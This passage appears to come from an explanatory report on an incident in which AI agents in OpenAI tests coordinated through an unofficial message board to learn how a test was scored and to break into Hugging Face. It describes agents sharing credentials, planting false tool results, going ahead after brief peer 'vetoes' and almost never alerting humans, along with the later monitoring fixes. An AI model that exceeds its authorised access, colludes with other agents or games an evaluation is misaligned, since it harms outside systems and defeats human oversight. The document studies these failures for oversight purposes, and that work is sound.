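Agents also sometimes used the board to restrain one another. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but first asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the custom of waiting for objections didn't always help. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

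### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent refused to take part.

The investigators had AI readers sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table lists the most relevant ones.

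| Reason in the agent's reasoning text | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a minority mentioned an assignment or helping others, but the board may have influenced some of the rest too. An agent could have joined the attack to find out how the test was scored, after learning from the board that it might find this out from Hugging Face. Its stated reason would be true but would leave out the board's influence. An agent that wrote about following its peers might also have attacked without them. The investigators had no time to check in detail how the stated reasons were sorted.

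Agents almost never considered telling a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that thought about it and none that did it. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### How the investigators read the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the activity.

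OpenAI then gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their check, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them and 6 more to a likely author. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the check, they might have described the attack from transcripts that left out most of it.

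Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping peers or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The AI readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rest ran on an internal research model. The investigators saw no sign that the readers had lied to them, but say they couldn't rule it out.

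The human investigators also misunderstood some of what they read. Until their third visit, by which time they had spent four days with the material, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the joint projects. It was part of an agent's name, usually that of PHASEONE[big], the main organiser of the cheating projects.

They also list what they couldn't establish. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and anything after 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and couldn't run the internal model themselves. At least 96 transcripts contained false tool results that agents had planted. The false results they found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge they might have missed more convincing ones.

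### A record that nobody was reading

The agents wrote mostly in English, but they abbreviated heavily and joined words with underscores. They often immediately understood messages that the investigators could follow only with a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

The channel wasn't part of OpenAI's design, so no software recorded it as communication between agents. But each message stayed in the repository's storage, and OpenAI later extracted about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. Having this record was partly luck, since agents that passed notes through a channel without storage would have left much less to read.

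The names on the messages weren't fully reliable either, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, and 19 agents then began signing messages cryptographically. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The investigators could usually tell who had written a message only because they also had the transcripts.

By late August, outsiders could name the agent that opened the board, follow an assignment from one agent to the next, and say roughly when hundreds of agents changed course. OpenAI's staff could not make out any of this on 11 July, when it could have helped them stop the attack. The information was stored, but nobody had put it together.

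### Did the board change what the agents did?

The board certainly changed some of the agents' behaviour. Several volunteers set up programs that would report how the test was scored once they had submitted their answers. The volunteers would no longer be running by then, so only other agents could use the reports. Without the board, they would have had nobody to send the reports to. Agents also used credentials that others had posted, which shows at least that the information had passed between them.

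Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of influence. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board that nobody ever used. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. Later on 10 July, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox, noted that this was a useful new convention, and made its own. The investigators found clear copying only in this last case. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have thought that a single custom was spreading from the start.

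The rush to join the attack is harder to explain. Its timing strongly suggests that the confirmed result drew agents in, and experiments on the spread of cheating make this plausible. But these agents also ran on the same model, faced similar problems and had a strong interest in how the test was scored. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Comparing agents on the board with agents that never found it would therefore exaggerate the board's effect.

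Some agents might have targeted Hugging Face on their own. On 13 May, an agent in an unrelated training run used someone else's exposed credential to look for a missing file there. OpenAI's report attributes this to the agent's own reasoning, not to a message from another agent.

The investigators' closest measure of influence was a score from 1 to 5 for how much each message changed what its reader did. When they squared the scores and added them up, a small share of messages accounted for most of the total, partly because squaring makes one reading with a score of 5 count as much as 25 readings with a score of 1. On the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, compared with about 90% of the communication rated most important. The scores are informed guesses about what the agents would otherwise have done, because they came from AI models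 judging finished transcripts.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. All eleven of the attack's leading coordinators were gone by then or soon afterwards, and activity fell. The drop doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents had stopped too and those that remained had found little they could use.

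The other accident came before the attack, on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the repository with an empty one, which removed the messages from an older board. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the test restarting, so the habit evidently didn't depend on the old messages. It may have come from training, or the agents may have rediscovered the idea because they again had impossible tasks and a shared repository.

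A replay could separate these explanations. OpenAI would need a simulated internet with a copy of Hugging Face, and the same tasks and budgets. It could run three versions:

- agents can use the board freely
- agents have no way to leave one another messages
- agents can read technical findings, but no requests, assignments or signs of how many others have joined.

If 60% of the agents attacked in the first version and 10% in the second (invented figures), the board would account for 50 percentage points. The third version would show how much of that difference came from know-how and how much from the other agents' requests and example. OpenAI would have to repeat each version several times, because agents that read one another's messages don't act independently, which makes a run of 1,200 agents closer to one observation than to 1,200.

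A replay that used less compute could restart single agents just before they first read about the attack and hide those messages from them. This would measure how the news affected an agent that had already spent days on the board, but not how those days affected it. Neither report describes a replay of either kind, and OpenAI has since deactivated the internal model and restricted research access to it.

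In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI found that agents with the instructions and software of its Codex product broke into outside systems less than 1% as often as agents with the lighter instructions it uses for research. The agents' instructions therefore seem to matter a great deal, but the experiments don't show what the board contributed.

### Where the two reports differ

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside report at 91. OpenAI gives a precise sequence of technical events but usually attributes them to "an agent" or "agents", so a reader may learn what happened at a given minute but not which agent had asked for it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report quotes almost no reasoning from the models or OpenAI's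 employees. The employees' reasoning matters as much as the models', because the report doesn't explain why staff made the decisions they did.

OpenAI's report explains the history better. It attributes the episode to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers, and traces the habit of leaving messages back to training. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, unauthorised communication stayed about equally common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began when models trained to collaborate through an official tool started doing the same elsewhere. If so, the habit predates the board that PHASEONE10841 opened.

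The reports also seem to disagree about when the July board began. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while the investigators date the main board's first message to about seven hours later. The investigators describe PHASEONE10841 experimenting with the repository for seven hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI probably counted a test entry as the first message.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate investigations would be, because OpenAI drew on the outside team's findings when it wrote its own report. The outside team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

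### What OpenAI could have noticed, and when

In a talk on 5 August, OpenAI staff traced the breach to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The table follows the later technical report, which gives slightly different dates for the first steps.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file. | The report mentions none. |
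| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The report mentions none. |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious network activity, and responders trace it to agents using a message board. | On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings down the repository, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. | OpenAI rebuilds the repository and resumes its security tests on 7 July. |
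| 8 July | Agents start a new board. | The report mentions none. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion. | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity. | Responders start stopping the tests that day and connect them to Hugging Face on 20 July. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The responders correctly identified the test and the board the agents were using, but evidently didn't see this as a reason to stop them. When the repository failed a week after the alert, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. What some employees had learned in May and June hadn't reached the people who decided whether to restart the test.

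The signals are easier to recognise in hindsight. A note asking for a file looks harmless, and the report doesn't say how many other alerts the responders were handling. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI says it has since extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning text and actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing software that ends a test if nobody responds, and rules for escalating signs of unauthorised coordination between agents. It has removed the shared repository from the research environment and isolated risky tests more strictly, and it plans to train agents to be more careful with messages from unverified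 channels.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since about 54 hours passed between the main board's first message and the first breach. But OpenAI is claiming this in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate. People also received an alert on 27 June and let the test run. The new rule that staff should pause when in doubt addresses that failure more directly than a better detector would.

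Most of the behaviours that OpenAI lists for its monitors, such as cheating, deception and sabotage, are things an agent can do alone. Such a monitor might have caught PHASEONE[big] planning to cheat, but someone would still have had to connect the other agents' transcripts to find out how many were working on its assignments.
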